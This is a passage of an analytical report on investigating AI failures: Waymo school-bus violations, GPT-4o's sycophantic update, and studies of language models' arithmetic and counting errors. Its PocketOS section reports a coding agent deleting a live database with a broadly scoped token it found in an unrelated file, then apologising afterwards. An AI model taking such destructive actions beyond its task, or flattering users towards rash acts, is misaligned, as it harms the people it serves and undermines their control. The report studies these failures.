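The violations continued. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes a letter in which Austin's school district complained that five of its 19 recorded violations came after Waymo wrote on November 5 to reassure it about software updates. Some of those cars may not have received the update yet, but Education Week (2026) reports that violations in Austin continued after the December recall. It also reports nine violations in Atlanta since May 2025. Any of those that happened before the August release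 must have had some other cause.

The NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a violation by a Waymo car in Austin on January 12, 2026. The car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up children. It sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the same bus.

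In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether a recall's fix was adequate. Opening a query doesn't mean that NHTSA has found the fix inadequate. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), most of the reported incidents happened after the fix. This is limited evidence that the fix failed, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the fix was complete, and almost twelve more months passed before the query. If the fix had halved the rate of violations, and the cars had driven about as much, three-quarters of the incidents would still have happened afterwards. But Waymo said that the fix addressed the problem, so the later incidents need an explanation, which the query is meant to find.

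The news report includes no reply from Waymo to the query. When the company announced the recall, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, had said in a statement quoted in Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) that Waymo had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers did, but that high standards meant recognising when it should do better. He also promised further analysis and fixes. The comparison with human drivers is relevant to whether robotaxis are safe overall, but it does not show whether this repair worked.

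The rule about stopped buses is simple, but the car must recognise the bus and its signals, which even the human assistant got wrong, and apply the rule alongside others. Getting out of a bus's way is usually right too, and the two rules conflicted only after engineers changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. Waymo did not disclose in its filing which of these parts are learned. If the predictions are learned, any retraining could make two rules conflict in situations where they used to agree.

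Engineers could add a written rule that overrides everything else, but it would depend on the same recognition of the bus and its signals. It would also need an exception for when that recognition is wrong, or a car might wait indefinitely beside a parked bus. Letting the car ask a person is a sensible exception, but it allowed the failure in January. As with the repairs to KataGo, preventing one way a failure can happen can leave others.

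### The deleted database at PocketOS

On April 24, 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for running car rental businesses. PocketOS and Railway, the company hosting the database, both published accounts of the incident, and each had an interest in who was blamed.

Crane, the founder of PocketOS, described the accident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. By his account, the agent was doing routine work in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system for trying out changes. It found a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and sent Railway a single deletion command. The volume turned out to hold the live database. The deletion took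 nine seconds, and the next morning customers arrived at car rental firms that had no record of their bookings.

The accounts differ on whether every Railway token had full access. Crane, who had created this one to manage web addresses and did not know it could also delete data, says that they all did. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes that Railway offered several levels of access and that this token had the widest, but concedes that the process did not make the right choice obvious and that the easiest route gave more access than the work required. Both accounts agree that the token could do far more than its job needed, which is the point that matters most for the cause.

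The accounts also differ about the backups. Crane believed they had been deleted with the volume, because Railway stored them in the same place, and he restored a three-month-old copy. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion made the backups look unavailable, but that Railway also kept disaster backups elsewhere. Railway then recovered the data, as Crane confirms in an April 27 post quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds* reports that three months of data were still missing after the recovery. That contradicts Railway's account but matches Crane's description of the situation before the recovery, so the article has probably confused the two stages.

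Several things had to go wrong for the deletion to do this much damage, and changing any one of them would have limited it.

| Factor | In April 2026 | If only this had been different |
|---|---|---|
| The model's decision | Delete a volume to fix a credential | The database survives |
| The token | Full access to the account | Railway refuses the command |
| The deletion command | Immediate effect | PocketOS has time to undo it |
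| The usual backups | Apparently gone with the volume | PocketOS restores recent data itself |

Railway changed the last two. Its dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours, and Railway now applies the same delay to commands sent by programs. It also delays the deletion of backups. Because the delay is conventional software, an engineer can check that it works by sending the same command to a test volume. The repair limits the damage without changing the model's decisions, like taking away the court agent's permission to delete backups.

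### Why the agent's apology is weak evidence

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, had failed to check, and had violated every principle it was given. Crane presents this as a written confession, but The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* warns readers that some of the details come from the chatbot's own report. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* connects the tone of the reply to the obsequiousness of consumer chatbots.

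The agent wrote the apology after the deletion, when the person who had just lost his database questioned it. A language model produces text that fits the conversation so far, and an apology listing broken rules would fit this one well whatever had led to the deletion. The conversation already contained the commands, the rules and the outcome, so a different model given the same text and question could have written much the same apology without having deleted anything.

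Some statements in the apology are easy to check against the session's log, which should show whether anyone asked for a deletion and whether the agent opened Railway's documentation first. The log would be equally good evidence without the apology. The apology's use of a rule it quotes is questionable, because the rule forbids destructive git commands, which act on a project's stored source code, and the command sent to Railway was not one of them. The agent may have stretched the rule to cover the deletion only when it was explaining itself.

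The log alone cannot show whether the agent deleted the volume because it guessed wrongly about the staging environment, as its apology claimed. An investigator could restore the session to the moment before the deletion and run it many times, clearly labelling the volume as live data in half of the runs. If the agent deleted the volume much less often in the labelled runs, uncertainty about what the volume held was probably part of the cause. If the label made no difference, the reason given in the apology was wrong. Anything the agent wrote before sending the command would also be more useful than the apology, because it could have influenced the deletion.

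### Looking for the decisive step in a log

An investigator who distrusts an agent's explanation can read the log of its actions and look for the point where it went wrong. This is slow by hand, so researchers have tried to automate it. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents logs of failed tasks from 127 systems of cooperating language-model agents. Each log is labeled with the agent responsible and the decisive step, meaning the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

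Zhang and colleagues then tested three ways of using a language model to find the same answers. The highest accuracy was 53.5% in identifying the responsible agent, but only 14.2% in identifying the decisive step. Some methods did worse than random guessing. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, then among the best reasoning models, were also too inaccurate for practical use. Both are now old, and current models may do considerably better.

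The labels would remain a problem even with better models. A step is defined as decisive if correcting it changes the outcome, so a person who picks one out by reading the log is predicting the effect of a correction. Testing that prediction would require correcting the step and rerunning the rest of the task many times, because an agent that chooses its words partly at random might succeed on a second attempt even without the correction.

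The definition works best when a single mistake ruins an otherwise good run. In the PocketOS log, the decisive step would presumably be the choice to delete a volume. But Crane had created the token and Railway had designed its deletion command long before the session began, so a method that uses only the log would miss two of the causes that were easiest to fix.

In the Tempe crash, correcting one of the early classifications would probably have achieved little, because the system would have discarded the woman's earlier positions again at the next change of class. The cause was this rule, which took effect at many steps, so an investigator searching the log for one bad step could easily miss it.

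### The flattering version of GPT-4o

Some failures show up only as a change across many conversations. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A flattering reply is usually harmless, but among that many users, encouragement to act rashly could have terrible results in a few cases.

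OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI had no release test that specifically measured flattery. Some expert testers felt that the model was "slightly off", but OpenAI released the update anyway, Roth reports in *OpenAI admits it screwed up testing its ‘sychophant-y’ ChatGPT update*. OpenAI may have given their warning less weight because it was vague, while the other results were numerical.

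The user trial was a particularly poor check on this failure, because people who receive flattery may well prefer it. In its first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It later explained more specifically that the update combined several changes, including a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. The new reward and the user trial both depended on users' immediate approval, so a model that learned to win approval by flattery would look better on both.

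This diagnosis is plausible, and it fits the theory that a system will sacrifice whatever its objective leaves out. Willison (2025) compared the fuller account to a good post-mortem of a service outage. But withdrawing the update reversed all its changes at once, so if the excessive flattery stopped, that shows only that the update contained a cause, not that the thumbs-up reward was responsible. OpenAI could test whether it was by training two versions that differ only in this reward and comparing how much they flatter people. Its published explanation relies on judgement about the combined effect of the changes.

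*GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* discusses press reports of people whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced, and observes that the pattern had existed for some time before the update made it worse. If so, going back to the old model could not remove the pattern.

### What one accident can show

A single accident can prove that a failure is possible, and a good log can show how it unfolded. One case can also refute a claim that a problem is completely solved. The robotaxi that passed a school bus in January 2026 showed that Waymo's fix did not cover every way of breaking the rule. But no single case shows how often a failure happens or how much a given factor raises the risk.

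A phone distracted the Uber operator in the Tempe crash. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 of its operators breaking its phone policy, although it rarely checked. Many more trips with a distracted operator must have ended safely. Investigators could show that distraction mattered in this crash by calculating how long an attentive driver would have had to react. To measure how much phone use raises the risk of a crash in general, they would need to compare trips with and without it, including the thousands that ended without incident.

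Accident records can also mislead investigators. The NTSB found that Uber's test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves. In 33 of them, another vehicle had hit the Uber car, usually from behind. An engineer searching this record for the fleet's most serious danger would have learned mainly about rear-end collisions, with very little about pedestrians crossing at night.

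Which failures become public depends heavily on who observes them and who chooses to report them. The school districts knew about Waymo's violations partly because Austin's buses carry cameras. The PocketOS deletion became well known because the company's founder wrote about it. A company that restored its database from a backup within ten minutes would have had little reason to tell anyone, even if its agent had made the same decision.

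Public accidents are likely to over-represent cases in which both the model and the safeguards failed. Someone who read only about those cases could conclude that bad permissions and missing backups are the main problem, when models may be making the same bad decisions far more often behind safeguards that work. Most of the evidence that could settle this is in private records of refused commands and reversed deletions. If hosting companies and agent developers counted these events, investigators could estimate how often an agent tries to delete something it shouldn't, without waiting for another company to lose its data.

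## Error patterns in a simple task: adding two numbers

An accident investigator may have only one failure to study, but anyone can ask a language model for thousands of sums and check every answer with a calculator. Outsiders usually cannot see inside the leading commercial models, so the wrong answers are often their only evidence. These errors are surprisingly regular, which rules out some possible causes but still leaves more than one.

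### Ten thousand sums for each model

Bie and colleagues at Google tested language models with the prompt "What is A + B? Write just the answer." For each length from 1 to 100 digits, they drew 100 random pairs of numbers of that length. They gave the resulting 10,000 problems to Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, and Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without the ability to run code. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have since overtaken them.

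The grading was lenient. The researchers removed any commas, took the string of digits in the reply that was closest to the correct sum, and checked whether it matched exactly. If the sum was 1234, a reply of "Maybe the answer is 1234, but really it is 9999" counted as correct. The true error rates were therefore, if anything, slightly higher than reported.

Without code, every model's accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers got longer, and most models already made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits. Models sometimes did better on longer numbers than on shorter ones, which length alone cannot explain.

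### Shifted numbers and close carries

Most of the mistakes looked like slips in the school method of lining up the two numbers and adding one column at a time from the right. In a misalignment error, the model seems to have shifted one number sideways before adding. In a close carry error, it carries a 1 from a column that totals 9, or fails to carry from a column that totals 10. The total includes any 1 carried into the column.

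| Sum | Correct answer | Mistake | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 482,915 + 130,764 | 613,679 | Shifts the first number one place to the left | 4,959,914 |
| 352 + 146 | 498 | Carries from the tens column, which totals 9 | 598 |
| 352 + 157 | 509 | Does not carry from the tens column, which totals 10 | 409 |

Broad categories can seem to explain almost any mistake, so it matters how often a random wrong answer would fit. Bie and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned only if its first six digits matched those of the sum produced by shifting one of the two numbers by up to ten places. They estimated that a random answer would pass this test about 0.002% of the time.

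An error counted as a close carry if the first wrong digit from the left was either one too high and next to a column totalling 9, or one too low and next to a column totalling 10. About 19% of columns in random sums total 9 or 10, and only one of the nine possible wrong digits would be off by one in the required direction, so a random wrong digit would meet this criterion about 2% of the time.

The two types together accounted for 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9% of GPT-5's, and for between 55.6% and 77.5% of errors in the other three models without code. These shares are too high to be coincidence. Claude made mostly close carry errors, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made mostly misalignment errors, so one fix would probably not work for all three. Some of the remaining errors were runaway answers, which were at least 50% longer than the correct sum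 and sometimes had thousands of digits.

### Tokens and misalignment

GPT-5 groups digits in threes, so a 60-digit number fills exactly 20 tokens, while a 61-digit number ends with a single-digit token. Bie and colleagues found that GPT-5 was more accurate at lengths divisible by three, especially for long numbers. The rate of misalignment errors also followed a three-digit cycle in GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, which appear to group digits the same way. The Gemini and Gemma models, which seem to use one token per digit, had no such cycle.

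The size of the shift supports the same conclusion. GPT-4o and Claude most often shifted a number by three places, and the Gemini and Gemma models usually shifted it by one place. In each case, this is the length of one full token for the model.

This is good evidence that tokens affect how models misalign numbers, but it doesn't show that three-digit tokens cause misalignment. The models with one-digit tokens made more misalignment errors overall. They also differ from the others in size, training data and many other ways, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of tokens. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which one-digit tokens gave better arithmetic.

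In an earlier experiment, *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) changed the tokens while keeping the models the same. It tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on sums of seven- to nine-digit numbers, with and without commas. Without commas, the models' tokenizer splits 8302080 into 830, 208 and 0. The commas in 8,302,080 force it to group the digits from the right, as people do. Adding commas raised accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 84.4% to 98.9% for GPT-4.

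Two controls make the grouping itself a well-supported cause of the errors in those two models. The first tested whether commas helped because they are common in written numbers, which would make the format familiar to the models. McCoy and colleagues had made a general argument of this kind in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), an early attempt to predict failures from the training objective. They argued that because language models learn to predict text, they should do worse when the input or the correct answer is an unlikely piece of text, even if the task has a fixed rule. But Singh and Strouse got similar results with much less familiar separators, such as the # in 8#302#080. In the second control, adding extra tokens without changing the grouping did not help, so the benefit did not come from having more steps in which to compute.

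When the sum had more digits than either number being added, GPT-3.5 was right only 8.25% of the time if the numbers were written without commas. In almost all of its wrong answers, the first three digits were correct and the fourth was wrong. An extra digit at the front changes how the answer divides into tokens, so its tokens no longer line up with those of the numbers being added.

This cannot fully explain GPT-5's three-digit cycle. The sum of two random numbers of equal length has an extra digit about 60% of the time, so this problem should be about equally common at every length. The short token at the end of a number is a better candidate, but Bie and colleagues did not test it by regrouping the digits.

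Commas do not help every model, either. *The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026) found that some newer models did as well or better with commas than without them, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did consistently badly on formatted numbers. Gemini was the only model tested that used one token per digit, so commas could not have improved how its digits were grouped into tokens.

### A small risk at each close carry

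Close carry errors seem to behave differently. Bie and colleagues suggest that a model has the same small chance $p$ of a mistake at every close carry, regardless of what happened at earlier ones. The chance of handling $n$ close carries without a mistake is then $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ is 1%, this chance is 82% for 20 close carries and 55% for 60. Random sums reach those counts at roughly 100 and 300 digits. A model that handles 99% of close carries correctly could therefore still get nearly half of its 300-digit sums wrong.

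To test this, the researchers selected problems with exactly 15 close carries and dropped wrong answers that were not close carry errors. They chose $p$ for each model to match its overall error rate on these problems. The formula then gives a probability of $p(1-p)^i$ that the first mistake comes after exactly $i$ correct close carries. Many first mistakes would come at the start if a model understood carrying on some attempts and not on others, whereas they would come late if it lost track as it went along.

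The predictions were often close, particularly for Gemma 3 27B. Several models were less likely than predicted to make an error at the last close carry, so the risk is not perfectly constant. The test also excludes everything after the first error, so it cannot show whether one error makes another more likely.

Even if the risk is constant, the errors may not be random. A model might always fail on certain combinations of digits, which would be scattered evenly through random sums. Asking the same model the same question fifty times would help to distinguish these explanations. Random errors should appear in different columns from one attempt to the next, whereas errors caused by particular digits should recur in the same column.

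### Errors that build up with length

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, reject the idea of independent errors. They focus on attention, the part of a language model that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. To add one column, the model needs only two digits and a carry. If it also gives a little weight to irrelevant digits, the resulting errors may add up as the numbers get longer, and the model writes a wrong digit once the total passes a threshold. Their formula for the accuracy $a$ on numbers of length $c$ is

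$$a = \frac{1}{\Gamma(q/2)}\,\gamma\!\left(\frac{q}{2},\ \frac{q}{2rc^2}\right), \qquad \gamma(x,y) = \int_0^y t^{x-1}e^{-t}\,dt,$$

where $\Gamma(x)$ is the same integral taken to infinity. The noise level is $r$, and $q$ is roughly the number of wrong digits that compete with the right one. In effect, the formula draws $q$ random errors from a bell curve whose width grows in proportion to $c$, and counts the answer as correct if the sum of their squares stays below a limit.

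When $q = 2$, it simplifies to

$$a = 1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}.$$

For addition by DeepSeek R1, the best fit was $r = 0.0039$ and $q = 2.3$. The table rounds these to $r = 0.004$ and $q = 2$, and compares the results with those for a constant risk per digit that gives the same accuracy at 10 digits.

| Digits | Errors build up | Constant risk per digit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | over 99.9% | 96% |
| 10 | 92% | 92% |
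| 20 | 46% | 84% |
| 40 | 14% | 71% |

If errors build up, accuracy stays almost perfect for a while and then collapses. A developer who tested only five-digit sums would have little warning of the collapse.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight repetitive tasks with about 200,000 prompts, using DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The formula matched most of the results well, including ordinary addition by the first two models, but it failed completely on ordinary addition by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers suspected that this model was switching methods as the numbers got longer. They told it to follow one method, which involved splitting both numbers into digits, reversing them and adding them in pairs. Its results then fitted the formula.

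This supports their suspicion, because only the instructions had changed. But the fit required $q = 0.56$, and it is hard to see what half a competing digit would mean. We also can't tell much from the good fits about how the errors combine. Raju and Netrapalli assumed that the errors reinforce one another, which makes the width of the bell curve grow in proportion to $c$. Unrelated errors would make it grow in proportion to $\sqrt{c}$, and a model that assumed this fitted equally well on average.

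The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Bie and colleagues tested where close carry errors occur in sums with the same number of close carries, while Raju and Netrapalli counted every kind of error as length increased. A model could have a constant risk of error at each close carry and a risk of misalignment that grows with length. Its overall accuracy would then collapse faster than a constant risk predicts. Fitting both formulas to the same answers, and counting the two error types separately, would show whether this happens.

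### What code execution repaired

Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better when it could run code, because it usually wrote a short Python program to calculate the sum. It was the only system in the test by Bie and colleagues whose accuracy stayed close to 100%. It still made some errors, either because it did not run code or because it copied the program's answer incorrectly. The researchers do not report how often each happened.

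Since the model was otherwise the same, this shows that most of its errors arose during the calculation rather than while reading the question or writing the answer. The repair would work equally well whether the model was shifting numbers or mishandling carries, so its success is not evidence for either explanation. Conventional software could also fix the remaining errors by sending every sum to the calculator and pasting the result directly into the reply. That is easy when the whole request is a sum, but harder when the sum is one step in planning a budget.

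### Models of late 2026

Mohsenvand (2026), in *Sketchpad*, gave newer models sums of up to 1,000 digits on October 31, 2026, with 20 problems at each length. The models ran at a high reasoning setting, which lets them write out a lot of intermediate work, with a limit of 32,768 tokens per reply.

| Model | 10, 30 and 100 digits | 300 digits | 1,000 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 60 of 60 | 18 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
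| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60 of 60 | 19 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 60 of 60 | 18 of 20 | 9 of 20 |

These models are clearly far better at addition than their predecessors, and they made no mistakes in the range Bie and colleagues tested. It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from the models themselves, because the earlier prompt asked for just the answer, while the newer models had plenty of room to work through the problem. Twenty correct answers at 100 digits are also compatible with an error rate of up to 14%.

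Eight of Gemini's 11 failures at 1,000 digits happened because it ran out of tokens, so they reveal little about its arithmetic. The errors of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 are more worrying, because their replies were complete and looked like correct ones. These replies had between 1 and 637 wrong digits. A carry error would often leave a single wrong digit, and shifting one number out of alignment would leave hundreds, but the number of wrong digits alone doesn't identify the cause.

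Neural networks can avoid these errors. Mohsenvand trained a small model to add one column at a time, with a conventional program moving it from column to column, and checked the model on all 242 possible column inputs. *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026) describes small models that add numbers of up to 30 digits without error after an AI agent wrote new weights into them.

### One error pattern, several possible causes

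A close carry error shows where an answer went wrong, but at least two quite different computations could produce it. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) propose in *The Lookahead Limitation* that models look only one column ahead. A language model writes the leftmost digit first, so it has to work out any carry from the columns to the right in advance. In 147 + 255, the first digit depends on whether the tens column carries. The tens digits, 4 and 5, add up to 9, so that column carries only if the units do. A model that ignores the units can't determine the carry, and may answer 302 instead of 402.

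*The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu et al., 2026) proposes that the model does take the later columns into account, but imprecisely. In the same sum, the two-digit endings of the numbers add up to 102, which is 1.02 times the 100 needed for a carry. If the model's internal estimate of this ratio is slightly too low, it will miss the carry. The paper estimates the typical error at 0.05 for Qwen3-4B, a small model, when it adds three numbers. With errors of that size, it would miss a carry at 1.02 about a third of the time and almost never go wrong at 0.5 or 1.5.

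Both explanations predict close carry errors, but not in all the same columns.

| The column's two digits add up to | Carried in | Column total | Looking one column ahead | Imprecise estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 9 | No errors | Errors |
| 9 | 0 | 9 | Errors | Errors |
| 9 | 1 | 10 | Errors | Errors |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | No errors | Errors |

Bie and colleagues sorted columns by their total, which combines the first row with the second and the third with the fourth. Counting the four rows separately would test the two explanations against each other using existing answers. Just over half of all close carries are in the middle two rows, so finding nearly all the errors there would strongly favour the first explanation.

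The published evidence for each is reasonable but comes from different small models. Baeumel and colleagues tested Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B on three-digit sums and found that the first digit was much less reliable when the tens digits added to 9. They calculated that a model looking one column ahead would get the first digit right 97.4% of the time, close to the 94.6% to 98.0% they observed. But this calculation treats all 19 possible totals of two digits as equally common. A total of 9 is the most common, at one pair in ten, so for random digits the prediction should be 95%, near the low end of the observed range.

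Wen and colleagues found that errors were concentrated just above and below the threshold for a carry, as their explanation predicts. They also changed the model's activations directly, a method called steering. Pushing the activations in the direction associated with a larger carry raised the output digit by one, and a smaller push was enough when the model was already near the threshold. These results are stronger evidence for the explanation than any pattern in the answers, at least for this model.

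The same approach did not work in another model. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) describes probes that could read carries from the activations of Olmo-3, a model with seven billion weights. In 64 pairs of sums that differed in one carry, Dalton replaced some activations from one sum with those from the other. The model never gave the answer that the swapped carry should have produced. The swap may have missed the activations that mattered, or the model may not use the carry in the form that the probe detects.

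## Evidence from inside the network: why models lose count

Researchers who study counting have found the same gap that Dalton found with carries, between what they can read inside a network and what affects its output. Counting is convenient for studying this gap because there is only one quantity to look for. Dai and Fan measured where 205 models lose count, then looked for that quantity inside six models.

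### An abrupt limit

Dai and Fan gave each model a row of identical items, such as the letter "a" repeated with commas in between, and asked how many there were. They started with one item and added one at a time, up to a maximum of 3,000. The models could not run code, which would have made the task trivial.

A model's counting capacity is the length at which correct answers stop being the norm. To find it, Dai and Fan fitted each model's record of right and wrong answers with two success rates,

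$$P(\text{correct at length } n) = \begin{cases} p_1 & \text{if } n \le \tau \\ p_2 & \text{if } n > \tau \end{cases} \qquad p_1 > \tfrac{1}{2} > p_2,$$

and took the boundary $\tau$ that made the record most probable. A single slip on a short row therefore hardly affects the result.

Every model with a clear boundary lost count well before the ceiling. The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 counted correctly up to 317, apart from a few errors. Accuracy typically fell from above 80% to below 20% over a range one-tenth of the model's capacity, or about five items for a model with a capacity of 50. Median capacity rose only 1.6-fold across release years, while context windows grew about 80-fold. In one product line, capacity fell from 622 (Claude Opus 4.6) to 179 (Claude Opus 5).

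The limit depends partly on how the row is written. One leading model counted to 89 when commas separated the letters but only to 19 with section signs (§), though the choice of separator should not affect a general method of counting. Some wrong answers were exactly 100 too low, as if the model had counted correctly and then written the wrong first digit. But when Gemini 3.7 Flash had to answer in words, 31 of its 62 errors past the boundary were still exactly 100 too low, so the slip must happen before the model writes its final answer, perhaps in its reasoning text.

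Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning switched on and off. The median change in capacity was zero, even though reasoning typically used 224 times as many tokens. They suggest that written notes are of little use when all the items look the same, because a model can write "23 so far" but nothing in the row marks which "a" was the twenty-third.

Reasoning helps much more when the items differ. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked models to count up to 20 distinct records scattered through a long text. Reasoning raised accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points in the twelve sets of models they compared, because a model could list the records one by one and find where it had left off.

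Counting a long row of identical letters is an artificial task, but it may measure something that matters for agents. Among 24 models, those with higher counting capacities tended to complete longer tasks in tests by METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can handle. This held after allowing for the models' general ability, with a partial correlation of 0.74. Dai and Fan found this relationship by searching through 66 benchmarks. It survives a correction for that search, but they do not claim that an agent needs to count well.

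### Reading the count with a probe

Dai and Fan looked inside six models with published weights, ranging from 20 to 120 billion parameters. They made the models answer without reasoning first and recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer.

A linear probe estimates a quantity from the activations with a weighted sum. If $h$ is the list of activations, the estimate is

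$$\hat{y} = w \cdot h + b.$$

The investigator chooses the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to make the estimates as close as possible to the true counts $y_i$, usually with a penalty on large weights:

$$\min_{w,\,b}\ \sum_i \left(y_i - w \cdot h_i - b\right)^2 + \alpha \lVert w \rVert^2.$$

The weights $w$ define a direction, in the sense that moving the activations along it raises the estimate. The network itself stays unchanged.

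A probe has thousands of adjustable weights, but Dai and Fan had fewer than a hundred row lengths per model on which the answers were reliably correct. Without the penalty, a probe could have fitted its examples perfectly even if the activations contained no information about the count. They therefore tested each probe on row lengths they had not used to fit it.

Below the boundary, the best probes gave the exact count 69% to 96% of the time after rounding. Accuracy was highest in the early layers and fell by 20 to 50 percentage points by the last layer. Dai and Fan applied the same probes to rows just past the boundary. A perfect estimate would rise by one with each extra item. In the earliest layer they examined, the actual estimate rose by 0.3 to 0.5 per item in five models and by 0.06 in the sixth. In the last layer, the estimate fell in all six models as the row got longer.

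Dai and Fan conclude that a weakened signal of the count survives in the early layers but the later layers fail to turn it into an answer. This is plausible, but the probes were fitted only to shorter rows, and a probe can fail outside that range even if the information is still there. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) fitted a probe to lists of 3 to 10 items and applied it to lists of 11 to 15. Its estimates levelled off at about 9.9, whatever the true length. When they also fitted the probe to longer lists, leaving out only one length at a time, it could usually estimate the omitted length.

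The reversal in the last layer is more striking evidence, but it has the same weakness. If the activations follow a curve as the count grows, a probe fitted to one stretch of the curve could give lower readings for higher counts further along. Fitting new probes to rows past the boundary would show whether the count is gone or only encoded differently.

### Finding features without choosing them first

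A probe can find only what the investigator thought to look for. Someone investigating the court's file-deleting agent might train a probe for "this case is open" and never think of one for "this case number is old".

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that looks for recurring patterns in the activations without labels. It turns the activations $h$ into a long list of features $f$, most of which are zero for any given input, and then tries to rebuild the original activations from them:

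$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d f + b_d.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j,$$

where the first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many features at once. An investigator then looks at the inputs that make a feature largest and guesses what it represents. If a feature were large for files from the 1990s and for almost nothing else, "old case number" would be a reasonable label.

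Sparse autoencoders are a good way to find possible causes, but their features are no stronger than probes as evidence of a cause. A feature that is large in every failed run may still be a by-product of the failure. Each feature's label is also a guess from examples, and the features leave out whatever the autoencoder could not reconstruct. Sparse autoencoders are most useful when nobody knows what to look for, so they are less useful for counting, where researchers already know.

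### Pushing on the count

Steering tests whether a direction affects the output. The investigator adds a chosen vector $v$ to the activations while the network is running,

$$h' = h + a\,v,$$

where $a$ sets the size of the push, and lets the later layers continue from the altered activations. If $v$ carries the count and $a$ corresponds to five items, the answer should go up by about five. Random pushes of the same size are an important control, because a large enough disturbance can change an answer for uninteresting reasons.

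Dai and Fan first steered along the probe's direction at the last token of the prompt, setting the readable count to values across the whole range that each model could handle. The answers almost never changed, although some pushes were large. In one model, a push of 20 items moved the activations more than half as far as a real change in the count would have. The only exceptions were in one model, where extreme pushes sometimes produced a single unrelated number.

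The count that a probe reads at the last token is a good guide to the true count, but editing it directly doesn't change the model's answer. A probe shows only that the count can be worked out from the activations, not whether later layers do so or whether they use the same direction as the probe.

Despite this result, the models may sometimes use the count. A language model has separate activations at every token, and those at each "a" contain a running count of the items so far. Dai and Fan shifted this running count by up to eight at every item from a chosen point in the row onwards, then measured how much the answer changed per unit of shift.

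| Model | Count shifted | Random shift of the same size | Count shifted, past the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.52 | −0.24 | 0.06 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.43 | −0.07 | 0.08 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.07 | −0.01 | 0.10 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0.02 | 0.02 | −0.01 |

In the top three models, shifting the running count in the middle layers changed the answer in the intended direction. A shift of eight items would raise Gemma's answer by about four. The same kind of edit had no effect in the earliest layer Dai and Fan examined, probably because later layers recalculated the count from the text. It also had no effect in the late layers, where the answer had already formed.

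The lack of response in the other three models is hard to interpret. Dai and Fan examined only four layers per model and may have missed the ones that mattered. The three models may instead use the count to produce the answer through a different mechanism.

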